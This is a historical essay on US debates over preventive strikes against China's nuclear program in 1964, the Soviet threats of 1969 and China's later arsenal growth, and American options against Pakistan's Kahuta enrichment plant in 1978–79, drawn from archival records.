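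George Rathjens wrote his critique, *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, in December, two months after China's test. Robert Johnson had compared American and Chinese strength and found China far behind. Rathjens replied that this comparison left out "a major feature" of the nuclear age, that a small investment in weapons can destroy enormous resources. He thought weak countries would almost inevitably become able to do unacceptable damage to strong ones, although China was probably more than ten years from that point. He also suspected that Americans would care more about losing their two or three largest cities than China would about losing its own.

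Johnson had already considered the possibility that China would have a few weapons that could reach the United States. He argued that its leaders would not use them first because they would not accept their own country's destruction. He may well have been right, but this does not fully answer Rathjens's point, because American leaders in a crisis might still have been unwilling to risk a city on that judgment.

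Rathjens also objected that Johnson had ignored how a strike might discourage other countries from building bombs. This was a fair criticism of the April study, which discussed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly as a possible excuse for attacking. But in June, Johnson had listed two such effects among the advantages of a strike. It would remove India's immediate incentive to build a bomb, and it might keep Japan from following. Rathjens asked only for more study of an attack, or at least of a joint approach with the Soviet Union.

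He was then on the staff of a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, led by Roswell Gilpatric, the former deputy secretary of defense. The president had set it up after the Chinese test. The committee considered an attack on China's plants as part of a drastic program that would also have included a blockade of France's nuclear test sites in the Pacific. Its report of January 1965 called for a vigorous policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, including an international treaty, but did not recommend force. The members wanted to encourage China to join arms control agreements. Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* describes how the president restricted the report to cabinet members, partly because it challenged his plans for the multilateral force.

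### The decision of 15 September

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that China was preparing a nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in the west of the country. In early September William Bundy, who had moved to the State Department, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack and would stir fears of war elsewhere.

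On September 15 Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, agreed on a recommendation, which the president approved the same day. They preferred letting China test to taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If the United States were already fighting China for another reason, they would consider attacking the nuclear plants. They also wanted Rusk to sound out Dobrynin about joint steps, ranging from a warning against testing to "preventive military action", and they proposed a U-2 flight from Taiwan over the test site.

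Some officials still favored an attack. That month Henry Rowen, a senior Pentagon official, again proposed a limited conventional air attack and called the implications of a nuclear China over fifteen years "horrendous". He argued that the first Soviet test might have encouraged Stalin to start the Korean War, and that China might be bolder still. Rostow replied that "with nuclear weapons comes caution" and that the Soviet Union had advanced less after it got the bomb than before.

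Rowen also warned that China might hand out nuclear technology more freely than the United States or the Soviet Union. Burr writes that, as far as he could determine, nobody in 1964 foresaw China's later role as a supplier, but the summary of this discussion quoted in the Los Angeles Times shows that Rowen did. Rostow's argument about caution did not address this warning, because a country can be careful about war and still help others build bombs, as China later did with Pakistan.

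On September 25, McGeorge Bundy told Dobrynin over lunch that the United States was ready for private talks about the Chinese nuclear program. Khrushchev had given Bundy some reason for hope ten days earlier by threatening to defend the Soviet border with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation" after hostile remarks by Mao. Dobrynin blamed the quarrel with China on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower. Rusk may also have raised the subject with Dobrynin, since his calendar lists two meetings with him in that period, but no American record of such a talk survives.

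Burr and Richelson consider it impossible to determine how much the coming election affected Johnson's decision. He was running as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, and he had joked to a reporter about the danger of Goldwater and "Red China" both getting the bomb at once. But they point out that he let Bundy approach Dobrynin in the middle of the campaign, though perhaps expecting a refusal. After he won, he still turned down Chiang Kai-shek's repeated demands for an attack. This suggests that the election was not his main reason, but the evidence is weak because China had tested by then and a strike had become harder to justify.

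Vietnam gave Johnson a stronger reason for restraint, because he was determined to keep China out of the war there. But the war could also have led to the "hostilities" that his advisers had named as an exception. On November 2 McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that its plants would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. When Johnson escalated the war in 1965, he deliberately avoided steps that might lead to conflict with China.

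Robert Johnson's work may also have influenced the decision. Burr writes that the April study may have ended serious consideration of an American or Taiwanese attack early on. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017), despite its title, claims only that Robert Johnson's papers "may have contributed" to the outcome. The exception that the advisers made on September 15 closely resembles his recommendation, and a short summary of his views reached the president's desk. But the presidential library's copy of the full study has no markings showing that the president or McGeorge Bundy read it.

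### Baotou and Lanzhou

The CIA's official estimate at the time of the decision was that China would not test before 1965. Its analysts still expected a plutonium bomb, because the other nuclear powers had all started with one. They believed that the supposed reactor at Baotou had begun running early in 1964 and that China would then need eighteen to twenty-four months to have a device ready, which put the first test in mid-1965 at the earliest. The test tower they could see at Lop Nur did not fit this timeline, so they suggested that China was preparing the remote site well in advance.

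The later steps of this argument were reasonable, but the reactor did not exist, and work at Lanzhou was years ahead of American estimates.

| 1964 | In China | American assessments |
|---|---|---|
| January | Lanzhou produces its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium | Lanzhou will not be in production before 1966, and probably not before 1968–69 |
| April | Workers at the Jiuquan complex make the first nuclear components for a bomb | Lanzhou is still incomplete |
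| August | Workers at Jiuquan assemble the device on August 19 to check its design | On August 26 the CIA expects no test until after the end of the year |
| October | China tests the device on October 16 | On October 15 CIA scientists expect a test within six to eight months |

Some people doubted the estimate. Albert and Richard Latter, two nuclear advisers, told a senior CIA official that his colleagues were "screwing up" by assuming China's bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, knew no more about Lanzhou than the CIA did, but he did not believe China would put up a 325-foot tower unless a test was close. He also took seriously a report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October.

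Because of this error, the United States could have attacked what officials thought was China's only source of bomb material and still not have prevented the October test. Suppose that commandos from Taiwan had wrecked only Baotou in the spring of 1964. China would have lost supplies for later bombs, because the plant made the uranium tetrafluoride that other workers turned into hexafluoride for Lanzhou to enrich. But an institute near Beijing had produced ten tons of hexafluoride, which contain about 6.8 tons of uranium. Since 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium require at least 3.2 tons of natural uranium, that stock was enough for roughly one bomb even if Lanzhou failed to extract half of the uranium-235, and the test would probably have gone ahead.

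Bombing both plants that spring would have achieved much more, because the attackers would have hit Lanzhou even though they misunderstood its importance. The effect would have depended on how much uranium Lanzhou had already sent to Jiuquan, the complex in northwestern China where workers made the bomb's core. If Jiuquan did not yet have enough for a core, China would have had to rebuild the diffusion plant or finish the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, which was still years from operation. Robert Johnson's estimate of a four-to-five-year delay would then have been plausible. If Jiuquan did have enough, China could have tested one bomb on schedule and then waited years for the material for a second. Burr and Richelson give no figures for Lanzhou's output that spring, so either outcome is possible.

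By September, bombing the two plants could no longer have prevented the test, because China had already assembled the device and needed nothing more for it from Baotou or Lanzhou. An attack on Lop Nur could have destroyed the tower and perhaps delayed the test by some months. An attack on Lanzhou would still have slowed the growth of the arsenal, but China might have exploded a bomb within weeks anyway. When the president's advisers favored restraint on September 15, they did not know they had this stronger reason for it.

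### The test of 16 October

Having decided not to attack, the administration tried to make the test less of a shock. On September 29 Rusk announced that China might soon explode a nuclear device. CIA scientists restudied the photographs of Baotou and noticed that its power lines had been ready by March 1963, so the supposed reactor might have started earlier than they had thought. On October 15 they reported that China could test at any time, though they still wrongly believed the bomb would use plutonium.

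China exploded the bomb at Lop Nur the next day. The president heard the news during a meeting about Khrushchev's recent removal from power by his colleagues. On October 19 Seaborg, of the Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). Later that day, the first evidence from radioactive debris collected by American aircraft flying from Japan showed that it had used uranium-235. In December, infrared photographs taken from a U-2 confirmed that the plant at Lanzhou was running.

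## China after its first test: the Soviet threat of 1969 and the growth of the arsenal

On the day of its first test, China announced that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Most governments in Asia reacted calmly. The exception was Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek wanted an attack on the mainland before China could put its bomb on an aircraft or a missile. The idea of preventive action came up again in Washington in the spring of 1965. Burr and Richelson recount that Navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. Naval intelligence thought China might be able to fire a missile at Hawaii from the sea within a few years, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

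### The first missiles

American analysts also misjudged China's land-based missiles. According to *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr 2000), they expected China to have intercontinental missiles by 1971, ten years too early, but failed to notice the medium-range missile it was deploying. That missile, the DF-2, entered service in the autumn of 1966, aimed at Japanese cities and American bases in Japan. In May 1968 State Department analysts were still trying to explain why it seemed to be late. China moved the DF-2 by road, which made it hard to find in satellite photographs, and around 1970 the CIA still could not identify a single deployed site.

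| Date | Step | Time since the first test |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | First nuclear test | |
| Autumn 1966 | DF-2 missile, able to reach Japan | 2 years |
| June 1967 | First full test of a hydrogen bomb | 2 years 8 months |
| 1971 | DF-3 missile, able to reach eastern and central Russia | About 7 years |
| 1981 | DF-4 missile, able to reach Moscow | About 17 years |
| 1981 | DF-5 missile, able to reach the continental United States | About 17 years |

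China developed bombs quickly and long-range missiles slowly, partly because the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval that Mao began in 1966, disrupted scientific work. For seventeen years after its first test, China had no missile that could hit Moscow or Washington. During that time the Soviet Union, a former ally, threatened to destroy China's nuclear sites.

### The border fighting and the Soviet soundings

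On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed dozens of them. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao meant the ambush to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces near China. Soviet leaders concluded instead that China had become reckless. On March 15 the two armies fought a larger battle on the island.

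The Soviet government then combined offers of talks with threats. Alexei Kosygin, the premier, tried to telephone Mao on March 21, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and would not put him through. Soviet radio broadcasts in Mandarin said that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads almost any distance and that China had no such weapons. In fact, China had begun deploying nuclear missiles in 1966. In June, Soviet bombers moved to Mongolia and Siberia and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On August 13, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, the region that contains the Lop Nur test site.

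That summer Soviet officials also asked foreign communist parties, including those of Australia, Finland and Italy, how they would react to an attack on China. On August 18 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a State Department analyst. Davydov asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations, much the same question that Kennedy had sent Harriman to Moscow to ask in 1963. Stearman answered that he could not predict exactly, but that his government would "most certainly want to keep out" of a major conflict.

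### Why Washington did not want China defeated

American officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told President Richard Nixon in a memorandum that the question was probably a curiosity (Burr, 2001, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*). Rogers put the chance of a Soviet strike at well under fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

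American officials and consultants also disagreed about whether a Soviet strike would be bad for the United States. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China was "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic consultants to the State Department replied that a Soviet attack would inflame Chinese nationalism, strengthen Mao and unsettle both Asia and Europe.

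Nixon was already looking for a new relationship with China. On a trip to Asia that began in late July, he had asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to Beijing. Burr and Richelson write that he thought China's nuclear potential made a fresh approach necessary, and ruled out a preventive strike. In August Allen Whiting, the China specialist who had correctly expected the 1964 test, gave the White House a further reason when he told Kissinger that the Chinese now needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union. A Soviet victory would have deprived Nixon of the main benefit he hoped to get from the new relationship, a Chinese counterweight to Moscow.

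Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had joined Kissinger's staff by 1969, had made a similar argument in 1963. He wrote that the United States should help the weaker communist power at least enough to keep Soviet pressure from bringing it "to heel".

The journalist Patrick Tyler argues that Nixon was prepared to accept a Soviet attack on China in return for Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Burr calls this thesis controversial, and it is hard to reconcile with the approach through Pakistan or with the administration's official policy of neutrality. An interagency study concluded that if the United States clearly supported either side, it would lose its chance of better relations with the other. Kissinger feared that all-out support for the Soviet Union might encourage it to attack. He also thought that openly backing China would be "practically to declare war on the USSR", so he proposed leaning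 toward China in smaller ways, such as trade.

A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had threatened to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear strikes on more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson found no support for this in the archives. The only proposal he found involving American nuclear forces was to raise their alert level if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons.

### How the crisis eased

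On August 27 Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign communist governments about an attack on China's nuclear sites. He did not mention that they had also asked the United States. Chinese leaders had dismissed the March broadcasts as an empty show of strength, but they took this news seriously. They began preparing to evacuate cities, told people to dig shelters, and mobilized the border provinces.

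Kosygin met Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, at Beijing airport on September 11. Zhou said Kosygin must know how little nuclear capability China had, and that with the Cultural Revolution under way China did not want war. But he warned that if the Soviet Union bombed the nuclear sites, China "would consider itself at war" and would fight to the end. He added that even a technically successful strike would bring "colossal political problems in the decades to come".

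The meeting calmed Chinese leaders for only a few days. When they read the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. Then Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of an attack on Lop Nur only afterward. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, came to believe that the border talks were a cover for a surprise attack. Most of the leadership left Beijing before the Soviet delegation was due. On October 18 Lin ordered China's nuclear forces to prepare for launch without first getting Mao's approval. The order included DF-3 missiles, although none was operational yet.

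The Soviet delegation arrived without incident, and talks opened on October 20. China had dropped its condition that the Soviet Union first admit that the old border treaties were unequal, and CIA analysts concluded that China had "flinched". Gerson considers this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a government to negotiate. The threats also led to what he says is the only full alert of China's nuclear forces, a result Soviet leaders almost certainly had not intended.

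The crisis also helped Nixon open relations with China. In October Kissinger let China know through Pakistan that the United States was withdrawing its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. China released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters, and in December Kissinger learned that this was a direct reply. He went to Beijing in 1971 and Nixon followed in February 1972. According to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, the opening "enormously enhanced" the American position against the Soviet Union. An American attack on Lanzhou and Baotou in 1964 might well have made the opening impossible.

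### Whether Moscow meant it

The most direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear attack comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978. In his memoir he wrote that Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that this would mean a world war, and that a few bombs on the nuclear sites would not stop a country of China's size from fighting back. Shevchenko is an imperfect witness because, as Burr points out, his memoir portrays him as much less hawkish than he sounded in September 1969, when he told an American diplomat that the Soviet Union might use "larger-than-tactical nuclear weapons".

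Soviet military activity also suggests that Moscow may have been considering an attack. Besides the bomber exercises in June, American intelligence detected a standdown of the Soviet air force in the Far East in late August. Air forces often ground their planes to prepare for an attack, but Kissinger thought the standdown could also have been a move in a "war of nerves".

Several facts fit a bluff better than a planned attack. The Soviet Union made its threats through newspapers, broadcasts and minor officials, and repeatedly denied them. News of soundings in so many places was bound to reach Beijing, which a government planning a surprise attack would have had good reason to avoid. The Soviet Union also consistently demanded talks, and eased the pressure once China agreed. The CIA concluded in 1971 that the main purpose had been to get China to negotiate. Gerson agrees, and finds no evidence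 that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though they may have considered a conventional one more seriously.

A bluff seems the more likely explanation, at least for the nuclear threats. But both explanations could be true, because a government can make threats to get talks while its officers prepare an attack in case the threats fail. Most of the released evidence is American, and historians would need Soviet records of the decision to settle the question.

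If Soviet leaders did consider attacking, they probably feared a ground war more than China's nuclear weapons. China had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers, according to the CIA. Mao had said in 1968, "With this little nuclear weaponry, we cannot be counted as a nuclear country." He and his colleagues instead threatened a long ground war fought by 700 million people. Most Soviet military specialists thought a first strike would leave China unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but they feared an invasion of the Soviet Far East, where Chinese troops could have cut the Trans-Siberian Railroad.

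Even so, China's few missiles made an attack more dangerous in 1969 than it would have been in 1964. The Soviet Union might have lost a city the same day if its strike missed a missile, whereas an American strike that missed a plant in 1964 would have left the United States facing a Chinese bomb sooner than expected. The CIA and the State Department doubted that Soviet planners could be sure of destroying every weapon. State Department analysts also expected the planners to worry that China would rebuild and that the war would spread, reasons Robert Johnson had given against an American strike.

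### From a small force to 620 warheads

China continued to build its arsenal slowly after 1969. In 2000 it had about 20 intercontinental missiles, compared with nearly 600 in the United States and more than 1,400 in the Soviet Union in 1976. American agencies kept predicting faster growth. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the "low-200s". The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, had earlier estimated about 200 and called past American projections "highly inflated and inaccurate".

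China then began to expand its arsenal much faster. By the Pentagon's count, it took 56 years to accumulate about 200 warheads and about four years to triple that number. Independent estimates also rose. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) put the total at roughly 500 in January 2024, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put it at approximately 620 in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same figure for January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that the stockpile had "remained in the low 600s" through 2024 and that production had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

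These estimates are not independent, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists also write SIPRI's chapter. They and their colleagues say they can reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they observe only if they assign up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. The rapid growth in missiles and silos is well documented because it is visible in satellite photographs, but the number of warheads is less certain.

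China has built three large silo fields, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into them. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China still has far fewer warheads than either country and keeps nearly all of them in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed.

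Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce more material to build many more than that. It reportedly started two large centrifuge plants in 2023, one of them at Lanzhou. It is also building two fast-breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. By some estimates the two could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, about 40 times the IAEA's significant quantity. China says the reactors are for civilian use.

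### India and the Nonproliferation Treaty

China's bomb also affected India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. After the 1964 test, intelligence reports suggested that the leaders of India and Japan were considering nuclear weapons, although public opposition made early action unlikely. Rusk encouraged secret studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" that India could draw on in a confrontation with China, instead of building its own bomb.

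Japan never built a nuclear weapon. India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974, nearly ten years after China. When India tested again in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Bill Clinton that one reason was the nuclear-armed neighbor that had attacked India in 1962. China's test gave India a motive, but the ten-year gap suggests that it did not by itself determine India's decision. Robert Johnson estimated that a strike would delay China by four or five years. That would have postponed the motive only until about 1969, well before India's first test.

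Concern about China also led American officials to support a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk told the Canadian foreign minister in December 1963 that the American interest in such an agreement was "95%" because of China. He thought the United States would probably not ratify it unless China joined. But the United States ratified the Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, even though China did not join until 1992.

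The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized China as one of five nuclear powers because it had tested before 1967, and it did not require China to give up its weapons. India had not tested by then and never signed. The treaty formalized the status that Robert Johnson had expected other governments to grant China once it tested.

### The forecasts of 1964

The most alarming American forecast dates from October 7, 1964, nine days before the test. In a paper that Burr published, the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs predicted that China would be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975. By 1980, Americans would have to consider "a possible 100 million U.S. deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. Analysts at RAND and in the State Department expected China to build a small force and act cautiously.

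In 1975 China had no missile that could reach the American mainland. It deployed the first ones in 1981 and had about 20 in 2000. Each of those would have had to kill five million people for the total to reach the Pentagon's figure of about 100 million deaths. The office had assumed that Chinese forces would grow rapidly, but they grew slowly for half a century.

The prediction that China would be cautious held up well for nuclear weapons in the first ten years. China did not use them or openly threaten its neighbors with them, and in the early 1970s the CIA still thought China wanted them for prestige and deterrence. The prediction was less accurate about China's use of force in general. State Department analysts had predicted in 1963 that China would avoid "rash military action" because it was weak, but in 1969 it ambushed Soviet troops, even though the Soviet Union was a much stronger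 nuclear power. Gerson argues that the bomb had little to do with that decision, so the ambush does not support the fear that nuclear weapons would embolden China, but it does show that Chinese leaders were willing to take risks even when they were weak.

The Pentagon paper looks less foolish after sixty years, because China can now destroy the four cities the paper named. With hundreds of Chinese warheads, a death toll of 100 million is no longer fanciful. Burr notes that some readers may also find the paper prescient in claiming that China wanted to be a world power and would pursue that goal mainly by reducing American influence in Asia and the western Pacific. The forecasts that China would be cautious, however, depended on the large gap in strength between the two countries. That gap has shrunk, so China's restraint in the 1960s and 1970s is weaker evidence of what it will do with a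 larger force.

Burr and Richelson wrote in 2000, when China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, that an attack would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". The recent expansion of China's arsenal does not overturn their judgment. A delay of four or five years in the 1960s could hardly have prevented a buildup more than fifty years later unless it had also led China to give up the bomb. Robert Johnson had found no reason to expect that.

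## American options against Pakistan's Kahuta plant, 1978–1979

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had already decided to seek a nuclear bomb when India's nuclear test of May 1974 gave Pakistan a stronger motive to build one. He made the decision in secret after India defeated Pakistan in the war of 1971, and in 1973 he opened negotiations with a French firm for a reprocessing plant. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew him in July 1977, continued the program.

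American officials concentrated on the plant that France had contracted to sell Pakistan. President Jimmy Carter had campaigned on the danger of nuclear proliferation, and in September 1977 his administration quietly cut off development aid to Pakistan because of the contract. France backed out the next year. A CIA study of April 1978 predicted that without the plant the odds of a Pakistani explosives program "would sharply diminish", and that even a very crude device was "probably many years away". By then Pakistan was well advanced in buying parts for a centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive.

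### How Washington learned of Kahuta

The centrifuge designs came from the Netherlands. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked at Almelo, where a British, Dutch and West German consortium enriched uranium. According to a Washington Post article by Don Oberdorfer, included in the CIA's *Staff Meeting Minutes of 27 August 1979* (1979), someone caught him reading secret documents there in 1974. He left the next year with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints.

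The United States had worked with the three governments since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret, as Burr recounts in *Maintain Impediments* (2019). In 1974 American analysts thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could start a secret centrifuge program "without our getting some indications of it", but the indications of Pakistan's program came too late.

British officials noticed that Pakistan was buying inverters, which supply centrifuge motors with high-frequency current. A New York Times report of April 1979, summarized in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), dated the discovery to 1977. Oberdorfer reported that a British diplomat passed the news to the State Department in late March 1978. "We didn't even know what an inverter was," an official there said later. Britain took another seven months to control exports of key items, and the United States took a year. Meanwhile, the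 British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric shipped 31 complete inverter systems. The controls stopped another 100, but Pakistan soon learned to make its own.

The United States nevertheless restored aid in October 1978. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, that he assumed Pakistan had "no intention of developing a nuclear capability". That same week Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told a senator that there were "indications" that Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges.

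By January 1979 the evidence was much stronger. Intelligence officers believed that Pakistan had "probably acquired all the technology" critical to running an enrichment plant. They thought it could test a uranium bomb by 1983 or, more likely, 1984. Pakistan was also building a small reprocessing facility near Islamabad. A State Department memorandum released by the National Security Archive estimated that the facility could probably separate enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year.

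On January 24 Arthur Hummel, the American ambassador, showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the American suspicions "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let American experts inspect any place in Pakistan, but his foreign ministry withdrew the offer. In June Robert Gallucci, the State Department's expert on the program, drove to Kahuta, took a few photographs and told the guards he was on a picnic. The French ambassador went to look later that month, and Pakistani security men followed him and beat him up.

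### Export controls, aid and India

The United States first tried to cut off Pakistan's supplies. In November 1978 the State Department asked twelve governments to keep sensitive technology from Pakistan, the first of about 300 such approaches in three years, according to the National Security Archive (2011). The exporting countries' shared control list covered only specifically nuclear goods, so it left out inverters, which can also run ordinary industrial machinery. A West German diplomat was confident that his country had "more than adequate controls", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

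Gerard Smith, Carter's special envoy on proliferation, admitted the limits of this approach at a White House meeting on March 28, 1979. "We can slow up the Pakistani program but we cannot abort it," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting*.

Under the Symington Amendment, Congress had already barred economic and military aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without accepting international safeguards. Officials were reluctant to apply the law because revolution was under way in Iran and communists had seized power in Afghanistan. Saunders and Pickering (1979) warned in *Mini-PRC Meeting on the Pakistan Nuclear Problem* that cutting aid could "further complicate our position in the turbulent Persian Gulf region".

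In early March Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, went to Pakistan to try to persuade Zia to stop. According to Hummel, neither Zia nor Shahi denied that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb, and both refused to halt the work. During the talks Christopher asked Thomas Thornton, a White House aide, whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan. Thornton answered, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

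A week later the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, told a meeting that Pakistan had clearly triggered the amendment, according to Rathjens (1979), in *PRC Meeting March 9 1979*. George Rathjens, who had criticized Robert Johnson's China study in 1964, now worked for Smith. The administration announced the aid cut-off on April 6.

Saunders and Pickering instead proposed giving Pakistan $290 million in military and economic aid to ease its fear of India, hoping Zia would then negotiate about the bomb. Their colleagues rejected the proposal, partly because Congress would never pay while Pakistan was so evidently building a weapon. On April 21 Hummel made a smaller offer to resume aid if Pakistan kept enrichment to a research scale and accepted inspection of its reprocessing.

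Any lasting bargain had to include India, because Pakistan cited India's nuclear program as its reason for refusing limits on its own. The Americans hoped that both countries would promise not to build or use nuclear weapons. But when the ambassador in New Delhi proposed this to Prime Minister Morarji Desai in June, Desai said he had already made such a pledge and Pakistan need only match it. He rejected a formal agreement, and said that if Pakistan was ready to test a bomb, he would act at once "to smash it". On June 19 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, asked for a "complete rethinking" of American policy, led by Smith.

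### The "far out options"

In *Pakistan*, a memorandum of March 14, Smith had already raised the idea of an attack by another country. He complained that a State Department strategy paper left out several possibilities, including a meeting of the UN Security Council and doing nothing. "On a more brutal plane", he asked whether officials should be considering the possibility or likelihood of "some other country sabotaging or destroying the Pakistani plants". He also wondered whether Israel should take the lead if the real fear was of a "Moslem bomb".

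The memorandum shows one official asking others to think about this, although the headline of the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"* (2021) described it as something that American officials "discussed". The word "likelihood" suggests that Smith wanted a forecast of what India or Israel might do. He may also have been hinting that the United States could encourage them, but he did not write that.

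Two weeks later, at the White House meeting, Henry Owen of the White House staff complained that the group had "barely scratched the surface". He proposed a small team to look for "far out alternatives" and "more adventurous possibilities". Nobody objected, and Christopher's summary included a working group to consider "some far out options". The words that followed "far out alternatives" in Owen's proposal are still classified, as are two lines he spoke just before. The agency heads had met alone for fifteen minutes before the meeting, and government historians found no record of what they said. The CIA's account, *PRC Meeting on Alternative Approaches to the Pakistani Proliferation Problem* (1979), has been released only with redactions.

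Owen's words could refer to sabotage, but also to an unusual security guarantee or a very large bribe. The rest of the discussion makes an American attack seem unlikely. The officials spent much of the meeting discussing how to reassure Pakistan that a 1959 security agreement with the United States was still in force, and one suggested sending an aircraft carrier to visit Karachi. Christopher did not want to organize "an international conspiracy of nations to harass the Pakistanis". The group even decided not to publicize the nuclear program, after two officials warned that this could look like undue pressure.

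In the third week of June 1979, the administration quietly formed Smith's task force of diplomatic, energy, intelligence and military officials. In August the New York Times reported that the government had considered pre-emptive plans against Pakistan's program, and the Pakistani government reacted angrily. Zia denied any plan to build weapons and said the United States was putting intense pressure on his government, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Zia denies that Pakistan plans nuclear weapon* (1979).

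Oberdorfer's article of August 27 was more specific. Officials "tacitly" acknowledged to him that covert American action to disable Kahuta was among the many ideas they had discussed early on, but said they had dismissed it "without serious consideration". At the CIA that morning, a staff member said that the article "poses no problem for us", and Frank Carlucci, the deputy director, called Oberdorfer one of the more "responsible" journalists. Carlucci had attended the March meeting and could judge the article's accuracy, but his remark does not confirm it, because the CIA may only have been relieved that the article revealed no secrets.

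On September 14 Charles Van Doren, an arms control official, told a closed meeting of a committee of presidential advisers that Israel was apparently considering military action against Pakistan. The committee included McGeorge Bundy, who had taken part in the decision on China fifteen years earlier. Published summaries differ on what Van Doren said about the United States. In the National Security Archive's version, he said Washington had no "preemptive plans" under "active consideration". The Indian news site Rediff reported that the United States had not discussed "preemption plans", and added "with Israel" in parentheses.

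The first version is a broad denial, but it would still be true if officials had raised covert action in the spring and dropped it. The second would rule out only joint planning with Israel. Van Doren had less reason to mislead a secret session than a press officer would have had to mislead reporters, and he had attended the March meeting. But he was not one of the agency heads who met alone beforehand, so he might not have known about a covert proposal.

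| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An American official raised the possibility that another country might destroy the plants | Documented | Smith's memorandum of March 14 |
| Senior officials asked for "far out options" | Documented | Minutes of March 28 |
| American officials talked about covert action against Kahuta and dismissed it | Reported | Unnamed officials in the Washington Post |
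| The government contemplated pre-emptive plans | Reported | New York Times, August 1979 |
| The "far out options" included sabotage | Inferred | The withheld passages and the Post's account |

No released document contains an American plan to bomb or raid Kahuta. The History News Network's *How close did America come to attacking Pakistan's nuclear base in 1970s?* describes a later radio documentary by the BBC journalist Mike Thomson about how close the United States came to a "paramilitary attack or bombing raid". The article mentions "talk of a military strike" but not a plan. A file on Pakistan includes a two-page memorandum of August 30, 1979, that the State Department still withholds in full. Its subject is also secret, so the memorandum shows only that the released record is incomplete.

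### After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan

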